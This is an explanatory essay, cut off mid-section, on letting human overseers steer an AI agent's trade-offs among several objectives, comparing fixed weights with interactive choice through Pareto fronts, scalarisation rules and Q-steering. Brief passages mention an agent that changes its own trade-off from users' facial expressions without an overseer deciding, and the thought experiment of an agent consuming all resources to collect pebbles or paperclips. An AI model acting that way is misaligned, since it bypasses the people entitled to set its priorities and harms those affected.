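# Letting Human Overseers Steer an AI Agent's Trade-offs: Interactive Choice Compared with Fixed Weights

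## What does it mean to steer an agent among its trade-offs?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks on its own, and those tasks usually involve several conflicting aims. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a water reservoir. Its operators want hydro-electric power, enough water for irrigation and little risk of flooding, but improving one often worsens another, so somebody has to decide how to balance them. They can do this before the agent goes into service, usually by giving each aim a numerical weight, and the agent then keeps to that balance. Alternatively, the agent can learn many behaviours, each with a different balance, and a person can choose among them while the agent is in use. Making that choice is called steering, and the person who makes it is the overseer, someone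 with the authority to set or change how the agent behaves.

Most knowledge of how people handle such choices comes from outside AI. Researchers in multi-criteria decision making (MCDM) have studied how people choose between conflicting goals since the 1970s, and clinicians who plan radiotherapy routinely weigh the dose to a tumour against the dose to healthy organs. Few of them had AI agents in mind, so the terms need to be used carefully here.

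### A cleaning agent with two scores

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a reward, a number it receives after each action. Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces this number with a vector reward, a list of numbers that gives a separate score for each objective. An objective is a quantity on which the agent should do well.

Take an agent that cleans an office during working hours. Its objectives are the work it gets done and the quiet it keeps, much like the conflict between cleaning and avoiding disruption that Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, mention. Vacuuming the corridor at eleven in the morning might earn +5 for work and −3 for quiet, and emptying a bin +1 and 0. What the agent does over a whole day depends on its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Hayes and colleagues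 define the value of a policy $\pi$ as the total reward the agent can expect to collect by following it:

$$\mathbf{V}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_1$ is the vector reward for the first action, $\mathbf{r}_2$ is the reward for the second, and so on. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen under the policy, and $\gamma$, a number that is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Since every reward is a vector, the value is a vector too.

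Suppose training has produced four policies, with their totals on each objective rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Policy A scores 90 on work and 20 on quiet, written (90, 20). B scores (50, 50), C scores (20, 90) and D scores (40, 40).

B gets more work done than D and is quieter, so nobody who cares about these two things, in whatever proportion, has a reason to choose D. B dominates D, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. None of A, B and C dominates another, because switching between any two of them improves one score and lowers the other. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative dominates it. The scores of all the Pareto-optimal policies form the Pareto front, which here consists of (90, 20), (50, 50) and (20, 90).

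A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy can improve one score without lowering another, but that doesn't make it a good policy. A policy that ran industrial machinery through every meeting and scored (95, 0) would also be Pareto-optimal, since no other policy reaches 95 on work.

To rank A, B and C, we need a utility function, which turns each vector of scores into one number according to somebody's preferences. The simplest kind is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a positive weight and adds up the results, with the weights adding up to 1. Another kind takes the lower of the two scores, which would suit a manager who thinks an office is only as well run as its worse score.

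| Policy | Work | Quiet | Sum with weights 0.7 work, 0.3 quiet | Sum with weights 0.3 work, 0.7 quiet | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 69 | 41 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 20 | 90 | 41 | 69 | 20 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Each policy on the front ranks first under one of these utility functions. D doesn't rank first under any of them, or under any other utility function that increases with both scores.

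### When the person gets a say

MCDM researchers classify their methods by when the decision maker states a preference. *A Hybrid Tabu Scatter Search Algorithm for Simulation-Based Optimization* (2025), a paper on runway scheduling, follows the usual division into a priori, a posteriori and interactive methods, with a further class for methods that use no preferences.

With an a priori method, the overseer states a preference before training. The office manager tells an engineer that work matters a little more than twice as much as quiet. The engineer turns this into weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and training produces A, so nobody ever looks at B or C.

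An a posteriori method reverses the order. The computer first finds A, B and C, and the manager picks one after seeing the trade-offs. Three options are easy to compare, but a real front can hold infinitely many, so some methods first reduce it to a few representative options. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) treats these pruning methods as a separate class.

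In an interactive method, the person states preferences during the search. The computer offers B, the manager asks for more quiet, the computer searches in that direction and returns with C, and they continue until the manager is satisfied. According to *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), this is useful when people do not fully know their preferences beforehand, when the front is too large to inspect, or when people learn during the search which trade-offs are feasible.

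Fixed weights belong to the a priori class, with the added condition that the overseer doesn't change them during use. Steering is harder to classify. It is a posteriori for the learning algorithm, since all the policies exist before anyone chooses and a change of mind triggers no new learning, but it is closer to interactive for the overseer, who makes each choice after some experience of the last one. The decision maker in an interactive method typically works towards one final solution and then stops, whereas an overseer has no final solution while the agent is running. This difference matters when interpreting the MCDM experiments.

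Hayes and colleagues describe six situations that call for keeping objectives separate, of which "review and adjust" is closest to steering. The user is unsure which trade-off is right and may later want a different one. So the agent first learns a coverage set, a collection of policies that includes a best one for every utility function the user might have. The user selects a policy, then reviews the choice before the agent executes it and switches to another if their preferences have changed.

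The review can also reveal a fault in the objectives. Hayes and colleagues imagine an agent that controls traffic in part of a city, with a single score for pollution. A map of the results shows high pollution around a school, where it should be low. The remedy is to score pollution separately for the whole area and for sensitive places such as schools and hospitals, which can change the set of policies the agent has to learn. An overseer who could only move along the existing front could not request this change.

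Harland and colleagues extend the scheme by giving the reviewer's job to the agent. Their agent starts from a default policy, observes the user's reaction (a facial expression, say), infers which objective has gone wrong and switches to another policy from its fixed set. They aim to spare people the work of giving explicit feedback. But if an employee frowns at a vacuum cleaner and the agent interprets the frown as a reason to choose C over B, the agent has adapted without the overseer making the decision. Harland and colleagues warn that a self-supervising method may hide problems, and suggest that the agent explain how it decides on each switch.

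### Why steering counts as oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects. They list adjusting parameters to improve results as one form of influence, and steering is an example of such adjustment. They argue that oversight is effective only if the person has causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions.

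For the cleaning agent, causal power means that switching from A to C actually makes the office quieter. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", controls that seem to influence a system but make no relevant difference. Epistemic access is more demanding, because the manager has to know roughly what A and C would be like and may have only the scores as a guide. If the score for quiet comes from a microphone in an empty stairwell, the manager can fully control that score but has very little control over the noise in the office.

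*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues, explicitly as an opinion, that foresight does not give an agent the right to decide, even if it predicts consequences better than every engineer, because trade-offs between cost, risk and duties to others belong to the people who answer for the result. That seems right for steering too, though it leaves open who should steer when several people have to live with the noise.

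Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists among an overseer's powers the ability to "disregard, override or reverse" the output of a high-risk system. Steering reverses only the choice of trade-off. The manager can go back from A to B at noon, but the meeting that A disrupted at eleven stays disrupted. Going back to an earlier setting is much less useful for an agent that sends payments or deletes files than for one that vacuums, and the overseer still needs a stop button.

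Steering also differs from approving actions one at a time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a designer noticing that a model's performance has drifted over many cases and retraining it. An overseer who steers also changes behaviour across many cases, but without retraining the model. This overseer compares trade-offs directly, such as (90, 20) with (50, 50), and doesn't review individual actions. An overseer who approves each action might instead answer "vacuum the corridor now?" forty times a day, and would see the trade-off only in the combined effect of those answers.

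The scores are averages, so they can leave out important information. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter choosing a route. The route that is quickest on average will do if the employer is relaxed about starting times, but the average is the wrong measure if every late arrival brings a fine. Similarly, a policy that scores 50 on quiet might be moderately noisy all week or silent except for one very loud hour, and an overseer who sees only the score cannot tell which.

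Steering also differs from giving feedback during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards what they preferred. Harland and colleagues object that this produces a single, static solution that cannot vary between users and contexts. Changing it requires retraining. Steering only changes which learned policy the agent uses, not the policies themselves.

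All of this assumes a sensible list of objectives. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that Pareto fronts and vector rewards become useful only once someone has settled which objectives are relevant, who authorises them and which ones nobody may trade away. For example, if the cleaning agent has no score for privacy, choosing a different point on its Pareto front won't protect the papers on people's desks.

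People hope that steering might help with scalable oversight, the problem of how to supervise powerful AI systems that act too often, or too expertly, for people to check everything. Researchers have stressed different parts of this problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) summarises Amodei and colleagues (2016) as asking how to make good use of limited human oversight in training, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) had in mind systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Much of the research uses other AI systems to help with oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes techniques by which less capable systems might oversee more capable ones, for instance by having capable systems debate each other. *Comprehension Audits* reports no literature on scaling up *human*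 oversight to large volumes of AI output.

Steering may help when an agent acts too often for people to check each action, because a single choice of policy can govern thousands of actions that nobody has time to read. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents working at superhuman speed and scale are hard to monitor and override in real time. Steering helps much less when an agent acts too expertly for people to judge its work, because a manager who cannot tell whether a score of 90 is deserved gains little from being able to choose it.

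### From interactive optimisation to AI alignment

The idea is older than its use in AI. Steuer and Zionts note in *Short MCDM History* that Kuhn and Tucker already considered problems with several objectives in 1951, when they worked out optimality conditions for nonlinear programming. Interactive methods followed two decades later. Köksalan, Wallenius and Zionts (2011) name three from the 1970s, which differ mainly in what the decision maker had to supply. In STEM, the 1971 method of Benayoun and colleagues, people looked at a compromise and picked the objectives that could be relaxed. In the method that Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg applied to running an academic department in 1972, people stated local trade-offs, meaning how much of one thing they would give up for a little more of another. Zionts and Wallenius published a method in 1976 that inferred weights from people's comparisons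 between pairs of options.

In AI, the argument started instead from the ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks that people had proposed for constraining AI. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) observed in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* that all of these frameworks require decisions to take account of several factors that may conflict. They argued that the standard approach, in which an agent maximises the expected value of a single utility, gives too little support for this. They proposed that the agent keep a vector of utilities and choose its actions by a non-linear rule. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) made this case against the claim by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton that maximising reward is enough to account for all intelligence.

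An agent could satisfy the 2018 argument with a rule that nobody ever changes, so steering needs a further justification. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert made a case for multi-objective reinforcement learning on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. A commenter asked whether an agent that computes a vector of scores and then applies a fixed formula to it is just doing ordinary single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. The commenter still liked the approach because it lets a person inspect the separate scores and change the formula on the fly, which no single objective allows.

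Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, recommend agents that learn many policies, because a new user, or an existing user whose preferences have changed, can then get a suitable policy immediately, without retraining. They also acknowledge that most algorithms are efficient only with a few objectives, and that most work considers two to four. A value system based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values would need ten objectives.

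## Why not settle the weights before the agent is deployed?

Learning one policy takes less computation than learning many, and sometimes one is enough. Hayes and colleagues recommend an algorithm that learns a single policy when the user's utility function is fully known and unlikely to change. For example, if the objectives are quantities of goods to buy and sell on an open market, their prices can serve as weights. Work and quiet have no market price, so the office manager has to find weights some other way, and one of the three policies on the front has no weights that would select it.

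### A policy that no weights select

Let $w$ be the weight on work and $1-w$ the weight on quiet. The weighted sums are then:

$$A:\; 90w + 20(1-w) = 20 + 70w$$
$$B:\; 50w + 50(1-w) = 50$$
$$C:\; 20w + 90(1-w) = 90 - 70w$$

As $w$ grows, A's total rises and C's falls. Both equal 55 at $w = 0.5$, so the higher of the two is never below 55. B always scores 50, so no weights select it, even though it is Pareto-optimal and would be best for a manager who cares about the worse of the two scores. B is convex-dominated, meaning that a weighted mixture of other options beats it. In an MCDM experiment by Korhonen and colleagues, many people chose such options.

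Weights also give poor control over A and C. At $w = 0.49$ the agent runs C and at $w = 0.51$ it runs A, so quiet drops from 90 to 20. Raising $w$ from 0.51 to 1 changes nothing. Hayes and colleagues describe how engineers cope in practice. They guess a reward, train the agent, look at what it does and adjust the reward until the behaviour is acceptable. The resulting policy can be much worse than the best one available. Their example is a controller for a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly. The first researchers used a scalar reward (a single number) and got acceptable results, but a later study found some better policies by trying several utility functions on the same task.

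How much it matters when the weights are settled depends on how strongly the objectives conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search with two objectives for better agent harnesses, the software that surrounds an AI model and turns it into an agent. On one benchmark, the Pareto front contained only two harnesses early in the search, and by the end a single harness was best on both objectives, so any positive weights would have selected it.

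### Would it help to alternate?

One could object that B is unnecessary, because an agent that runs A one day and C the next averages (55, 55), which beats B on both objectives.

The theory partly supports this. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if the agent may choose at random, but can miss some if it must always take the same action in the same situation. When the agent may choose at random, B is no longer on the Pareto front.

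But is a mixture of A and C really better than B for the people in the office? That depends on whether they care about average results or about each day. Hayes and colleagues distinguish two criteria. Let $\mathbf{R}$ be the vector of total rewards from one run of the agent, and $u$ the utility function:

$$\text{Scalarised expected returns: } u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}]) \qquad \text{Expected scalarised returns: } \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{R})]$$

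The first criterion applies $u$ to the average scores across runs, while the second applies $u$ to each run's scores and then averages the results. Suppose a run is one day, each policy gets the same scores every day, and $u$ is the lower of the two scores. By the first criterion, alternating is worth 55 and B is worth 50. By the second, alternating is worth 20, because every day is either noisy or unproductive, while B is still worth 50.

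With a weighted sum the two criteria always agree, so a manager who can only state weights cannot say that every day matters, even when it clearly does. Hayes and colleagues point out that a patient may have only one chance to choose a treatment, and would probably object to a random choice of medicine. They would also rule out a reservoir policy that might open the gates and drain the whole reservoir, however good its other outcomes are.

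Someone also has to decide what counts as a run. If the agent switches from A to C at noon, each day might come to about (55, 55), and B is again the worse choice unless people care about each morning separately.

Mixing doesn't solve the problem of control either. At $w = 0.5$ every mixture of A and C scores 55, and at any other weight one of the pure policies scores highest, so no choice of weights makes the even mixture the unique best policy. Qiu and colleagues make the same point with two actions worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2).

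### Weights depend on units

Suppose the manager settles on weights of 0.6 for work and 0.4 for quiet. A scores 62 and C scores 48, so the agent runs A. Then a technician replaces the quiet scale, which ran from 0 to 100, with one that runs from 0 to 200. The office sounds the same, but A is now (90, 40) and C is (20, 180). The same weights now give A 70 and C 84, so the agent runs C. To restore A's original proportional lead, the manager would have to change the weights to 0.75 and 0.25. A weight of 0.6 for work therefore means very little without the units.

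Smith and colleagues call this the objective calibration problem and consider it an unsolved difficulty in multi-objective reinforcement learning. It also comes up when developers train language models with separate rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) says the dominant practical workaround is to combine these rewards in a weighted sum, and lists sensitivity to scale among that method's faults.

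A common remedy is to normalise each reward before adding. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the formula for an image generator. From each reward $r$ the training procedure subtracts the average for the current batch, $\mu$, and then divides by the standard deviation, $\sigma$, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

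$$z = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

This stops a reward from dominating just because its numbers are large. It follows a scheme from *GDPO* (2026), which showed that applying a popular training algorithm directly to several rewards can produce the same learning signal for quite different combinations of rewards.

Even after normalising, what a weight means depends on the batch, because results are measured relative to their spread in the current batch. If the cleaning agent's behaviours in one batch are all about equally quiet, a tiny difference in noise will count for as much as a large difference in work, even though nobody chose that trade-off.

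### Other rules that can be set in advance

A manager who wants B can still arrange for it before deployment by using a rule other than a weighted sum. The simplest is a threshold, where the agent must score at least 45 for quiet and then get as much work done as it can. This rule selects B, because A scores below 45 for quiet and B beats C on work by 50 to 20. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) favour constraints or strict orderings for absolute priorities, because in a weighted sum a high score on one objective can hide a serious violation of another.

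The drawback is the sharp cutoff. A policy that scored (90, 44) would lose to B because it fell one point short on quiet. Smith and colleagues tried a smoother function that gives diminishing returns for gains and rapidly growing penalties for losses. In a toy problem called BreakableBottles, an agent with this kind of flexible trade-off found a solution more quickly than one that had to reach a safety threshold before it could work on performance.

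A lexicographic rule ranks the objectives and uses a lower one only to break ties on those above it. The agent runs C if quiet comes first and A if work comes first. Exact ties are rare, so the second objective hardly ever affects the choice. With quiet first, a policy that scored 0 for work and 91 for quiet would beat C. A comment under the post by Smith and colleagues adds that such a ranking becomes unwieldy with many objectives. The rule makes most sense with a threshold, so that the first objective has priority only until it is good enough.

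Chebyshev scalarisation (many papers spell it Tchebycheff) keeps the weights but applies them differently. It starts from an ideal point $\mathbf{z}$, the best score that any policy reaches on each objective separately, which here is (90, 90). For each policy it measures the shortfall on every objective, multiplies it by a weight $\lambda_i$, and keeps only the largest result:

$$\max_i \; \lambda_i \,\bigl(z_i - V_i(\pi)\bigr)$$

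The agent runs the policy for which this number is smallest. With equal weights, that is B:

| Policy | Shortfall on work | Shortfall on quiet | Largest weighted shortfall (weights 0.5 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70 | 35 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 70 | 0 | 35 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 25 |

The agent runs B when the weight on work is between about 0.36 and 0.64, C when it is lower, and A when it is higher, so each of the three policies can be selected. Qiu and colleagues prove the general result that, with suitable weights, Chebyshev scalarisation can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not the agent may mix policies. *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) places Chebyshev scalarisation and the weighted sum in a single family of rules, with a parameter $p$ that controls how much the largest shortfall counts. At $p = 1$ the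 rule adds up the weighted shortfalls, and at $p = \infty$ only the largest counts.

The Chebyshev rule works less neatly in practice. The ideal point is usually unknown before training, so *GraphAllocBench* (2026) had to use a moving estimate of it. Of the rules it tested, a smoothed Chebyshev rule was the most robust on fronts with deep hollows like the one around B. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested weighted sums and the Chebyshev rule on a simulated submarine that looks for treasure, where more valuable treasure is further away and each step loses a point. They trained a separate agent for each of 11 weight settings, and also tried a larger task with three objectives. They report that such rules favoured certain regions of the front and often lost good solutions that training had already found. An algorithm that learned many policies at once learned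 faster on the treasure task.

Chebyshev weights also depend on units. With weights of 0.65 on work and 0.35 on quiet, the agent runs A, but the agent runs B if the technician doubles the quiet scale.

So the failure of weighted sums to find B is a good argument against weighted sums, but a weak one for steering. If the manager already knew that B was right, an engineer could even do without these rules. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that a reward of +1 for each action that matches a desired deterministic policy, and −1 for each that doesn't, can induce that policy. But the manager would still have the difficulty of knowing that B exists and is the one to ask for.

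### The case for deciding first

Decision analysts have long argued that people can work out what they want before they look at the options. The standard text is *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, first published in 1976. In their approach an analyst questions the decision maker and builds an explicit value function, which then ranks whatever options turn up. The simplest form is additive:

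$$v(\mathbf{x}) = k_1 v_1(x_1) + k_2 v_2(x_2)$$

Each $v_i$ runs from 0 for the worst score under consideration to 1 for the best, and the constants $k_i$ add up to 1. The form requires, roughly, that the value of an improvement on one objective doesn't depend on the levels of the others, and the analyst has to check that this holds.

This looks like a weighted sum again, but the $v_i$ can curve. Suppose the manager says that raising quiet from 20 to 50 brings 80% of the benefit of raising it all the way to 90, and that the same goes for work. With equal constants, A and C are each worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.8. Doubling the quiet scale makes no difference, because the worst score still maps to 0 and the best to 1. The constants also have a concrete meaning. They compare the benefit of moving quiet from its worst score to its best with the benefit of doing the same for work. (If somebody adds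 a much louder policy to the list, the range changes and the manager has to answer again.)

A fixed rule, whatever its form, also has practical advantages. A team with one policy to release can spend its whole testing budget on that policy. An auditor can compare what the agent did with what its owner wrote down, without reconstructing who changed which setting and when. The agent treats people the same from day to day, and the people the rule will affect can see it and debate it beforehand.

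Hayes and colleagues object that a scalar reward leaves decisions to engineers, who must guess the preferences of, say, the government responsible for a reservoir. This fairly describes common practice, but the objection concerns who chooses the weights and how much they know about the consequences. A council could look at the options, vote publicly on a trade-off and fix it before deployment. It would do better to debate results like (90, 20) and (50, 50) than weights like 0.6, because the weights depend so much on units.

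Fixing the weights in advance also protects against pressure in the moment. A manager expecting an important client at three o'clock will be tempted to sacrifice everybody's quiet for a clean lobby. A rule fixed in January removes that temptation, but it also removes the option when there is a good reason to use it. Changing course can itself cause problems. Hayes and colleagues describe how a switch of policy in military purchasing can bring financial penalties, extra training costs and a period with unbalanced forces.

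These arguments seem strongest for limits that people agree on and expect to keep, and weakest for fine adjustments between acceptable policies. An organisation can fix those limits before deployment and let overseers make the fine adjustments afterwards.

### Is one reward enough?

The dispute mentioned earlier, about whether a single number can capture an agent's goals, underlies the choice of weights. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that a scalar reward is sufficient for intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues agree that reward is important but deny that a scalar is sufficient. The two papers differ on five points.

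Silver and colleagues write that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew and colleagues reply that linear weights cannot reach solutions in the concave parts of a Pareto front, and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order, in which one objective takes strict priority over another.

Later mathematical work mostly supports this reply. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that an ordinary reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, can rank all policies in the same order as a multi-objective rule only if that rule is equivalent to a linear weighting. This excludes threshold rules, lexicographic rules and the lower-of-two-scores rule, except in trivial cases. They consider the whole ranking because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the second-best ones correctly.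 Their result is compatible with the trick of rewarding each action that B would take, because that trick ranks B first but does not rank the other policies sensibly.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identify five axioms that a person's preferences must satisfy for a scalar reward to suffice. One is completeness, which requires the person to be able to compare any two prospects. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses, this excludes goals that a person finds incomparable. Another is independence, which requires that a person who prefers one prospect to another still prefers it after both are mixed with the same third prospect.

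A threshold on average scores violates independence. Under a rule that requires average quiet of at least 45 and then prefers more work, B beats A because A fails the requirement. Mixing each option half and half with C reverses the preference. B with C averages 35 for work and 70 for quiet, while A with C averages 55 for both. Both mixtures pass, and A with C gets more work done. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case. The reversal could mean that the threshold rule is irrational or that independence is too strict a requirement. A third possibility is that the limit applies to every day rather than to the average. A mixed with C then fails on half the days, and the reversal disappears.

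Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective learning as a specialised problem, and argue that a solution to the general problem will cover the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues argue that the scalar case is the special one, because a scalar is a vector with one entry. Each view is right in its own sense. Vectors can express more than scalars, but Bowling and colleagues point out that using this extra expressiveness means violating at least one axiom.

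Silver and colleagues argue that abilities can emerge from a simple reward. They imagine an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect enough of them, it might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and perhaps found a company. Vamplew and colleagues accept that some abilities, such as knowledge and imitation, could emerge this way. They doubt that the ability to generalise to new tasks would, because an agent that has only seen one reward has no basis for adapting if that reward changes significantly.

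Silver and colleagues suggest that a squirrel's perception, memory and planning may all serve a single reward, such as relieving hunger. Vamplew and colleagues reply that although evolution selects for reproduction, the animals it produces have many separate drives, such as pain, which needs an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait for hours or days. They grant that an agent with a single scalar reward might also develop internal rewards, but they think it is more practical to design them in.

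Even if a scalar reward were enough for intelligence, Vamplew and colleagues would not want to build general AI on it. They compare the pebble collector to the well-known thought experiment about a superintelligent agent that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They add that nobody should expect to specify the right reward on the first attempt.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions on the first four points, because Silver and colleagues are mainly explaining where intelligence comes from, and their theory could be true of an agent that nobody should deploy. The fifth point is the one that matters for oversight. Silver and colleagues allow for people supplying the reward, which they might do through a thumbs-up or a questionnaire. An overseer could change such an agent's priorities by changing the reward, but the agent would then have to learn its new behaviour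 from experience, a delay that steering avoids.

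## How can an agent change its trade-off without being retrained?

An agent can switch to a new trade-off immediately if it has already learned the behaviour for it. Training therefore has to cover many trade-offs before deployment. Engineers can store the results as separate policies, let the agent alternate between a few of them, or build one policy that takes the desired trade-off as an input.

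### A stored set of policies

For the cleaning agent, the engineer stores policies A, B and C with their scores. When the manager picks C, the agent loads C and carries on. If the manager supplies a utility function, the computer applies it to the three pairs of scores and loads the policy with the highest utility. The switch can also be automatic, as in Harland and colleagues' agent, which responds to a user's facial expression.

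Finding the policies is harder than switching between them. Training once for each of many weights would miss B. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) introduced Pareto Q-learning, which estimates a vector of future rewards for each action instead of a weighted sum. With enough exploration, it can learn the whole front of deterministic policies, including ones like B. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) uses existing algorithms to find the front by solving a series of single-objective problems.

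A short list of policies is good for oversight because a team can test every policy on it. But the list grows quickly as objectives are added. If weights move in steps of 0.1, two objectives give 11 possible settings and three give 66. The ten objectives of a value system based on Schwartz's theory would give 92,378. Nobody could check all of those settings, even though many would select the same policy.

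### Moving the average towards a target

An agent that stores only policies A and C can still offer trade-offs between them by alternating. Q-steering automates this. The overseer sets a target pair of average scores, and the agent keeps switching between its base policies so that its averages approach the target.

The idea comes from *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning* (Mannor and Shimkin, 2004), which illustrates it with a heater and a cooler. The heater brings the temperature above the desired range, and the cooler brings it below. The agent can still keep the long-run average in range by cooling whenever the average so far is too high and heating whenever it is too low. With several objectives, the average is a point with one coordinate for each objective's score. The agent finds the direction from that point to the nearest acceptable point and runs the policy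 that makes the most progress in that direction.

In its simplest form, with known scores and one switch a day, the rule is:

$$\pi_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; (\mathbf{t} - \bar{\mathbf{m}}) \cdot \mathbf{V}(\pi)$$

Here $\mathbf{t}$ is the target, $\bar{\mathbf{m}}$ is the average so far and $\mathbf{V}(\pi)$ contains the daily scores of a base policy. Suppose the target has been (55, 55) for ten days and the agent has alternated between A and C, so its average is (55, 55). The manager now wants a quieter office and moves the target to (41, 69). The target minus the average is then (−14, +14). The rule gives −14 × 90 + 14 × 20 = −980 for A and −14 × 20 + 14 × 90 = +980 for C, so the agent runs C.

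| After day | Policy run that day | Average work | Average quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A or C | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 11 | C | 51.8 | 58.2 |
| 14 | C | 45.0 | 65.0 |
| 17 | C | 40.6 | 69.4 |
| 18 | A | 43.3 | 66.7 |
| 20 | C | 41.0 | 69.0 |

The agent runs C for seven days in a row, until the average is slightly quieter than the target. It runs A on day 18, then C on the next two days, and reaches the target exactly. If nobody moves the target again, the agent will run A on about three days in ten.

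The example also shows a drawback of averaging over the whole past. If the agent had alternated for 100 days before the manager moved the target, it would need 67 days of C to bring the average down, to compensate for noise that people had already put up with. An engineer could avoid this by restarting the average each time the target moves. Running C, A and C would then bring the average to (43.3, 66.7) in three days.

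The timing of a switch also matters, because A's scores describe a whole day that begins at the charging station and no longer apply if the agent abandons A halfway down a corridor. Mannor and Shimkin therefore assume that there is some situation to which the agent always returns. *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew and colleagues, 2017) compared two algorithms that build on this geometry, Q-steering and w-steering. Both did substantially better than single deterministic policies, and Q-steering clearly beat w-steering when the agent had no information about which situations recur. In a demonstration, a person looked at a picture of the Pareto front and moved the target, although the agent was still learning at the time. Another test applied Q-steering to a home battery charged by solar panels.

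Q-steering controls averages, so it has the same problem as alternating. With a target of (55, 55), no single day scores 55 on both. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a similar case where choosing at random between two policies, with probabilities 0.65 and 0.35, beats a third policy on both average scores. It warns that such varied behaviour may not suit every setting. Q-steering seems better suited to a battery, where people care about the monthly total, than to an office.

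### One policy with a dial

A preference-conditioned policy is a single neural network that receives a preference vector, such as 0.7 for work and 0.3 for quiet, along with its observations. During training, the computer repeatedly draws a new vector and rewards the agent according to it. After training, the overseer can change the agent's behavior by changing the numbers. How an overseer arrives at the numbers is a separate problem. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2024), in *Promptable Behaviors*, describe why a household might want this. A robot looking for an object at midnight should avoid bumping into things and waking a child, while a user in a hurry would accept a few bumps.

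Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCHC*, built such a policy for a humanoid robot. One task was to get up after a fall, with energy efficiency and resistance to pushes as the objectives. They tested five settings in simulation, with 1,000 parallel runs each, and counted how often the robot stayed standing under strong pushes:

| Weight on energy efficiency | Weight on resistance | Average energy (joules) | Stayed standing |
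|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 463 | 62% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 481 | 68% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 518 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 583 | 92% |
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 666 | 97% |

The robot followed the requested order at every step, but equal increases in the weight had unequal effects. Moving the weight on resistance from 0.50 to 0.75 raised the success rate by 16 points, while moving it from 0.75 to 1.00 added only 5 points and increased energy use. An overseer who assumed a linear effect would probably choose a poor weight.

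Li and colleagues found that their single policy, which handles every setting, performed comparably to separate policies they trained for particular settings. When they switched the preference from one extreme to the other mid-task, the robot changed its behaviour without falling. Their preference vector covers only the two competing objectives. Other rewards, which keep the robot's basic movement stable, have the same weight at every setting, so the overseer can't trade them away. This is one way to combine steering with priorities fixed in advance. The method mainly suits tasks with two objectives.

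### Steering a language model

The earlier approach for language models was to merge separately trained copies. Vamplew and colleagues report the reasoning of Ramé and colleagues, who thought it impractical to learn a full set of policies for very large models. Their method, Rewarded Soups, starts from one pre-trained model and trains a copy for each objective. It then averages the copies' parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network:

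$$\theta = w\,\theta_{\text{helpful}} + (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{harmless}}$$

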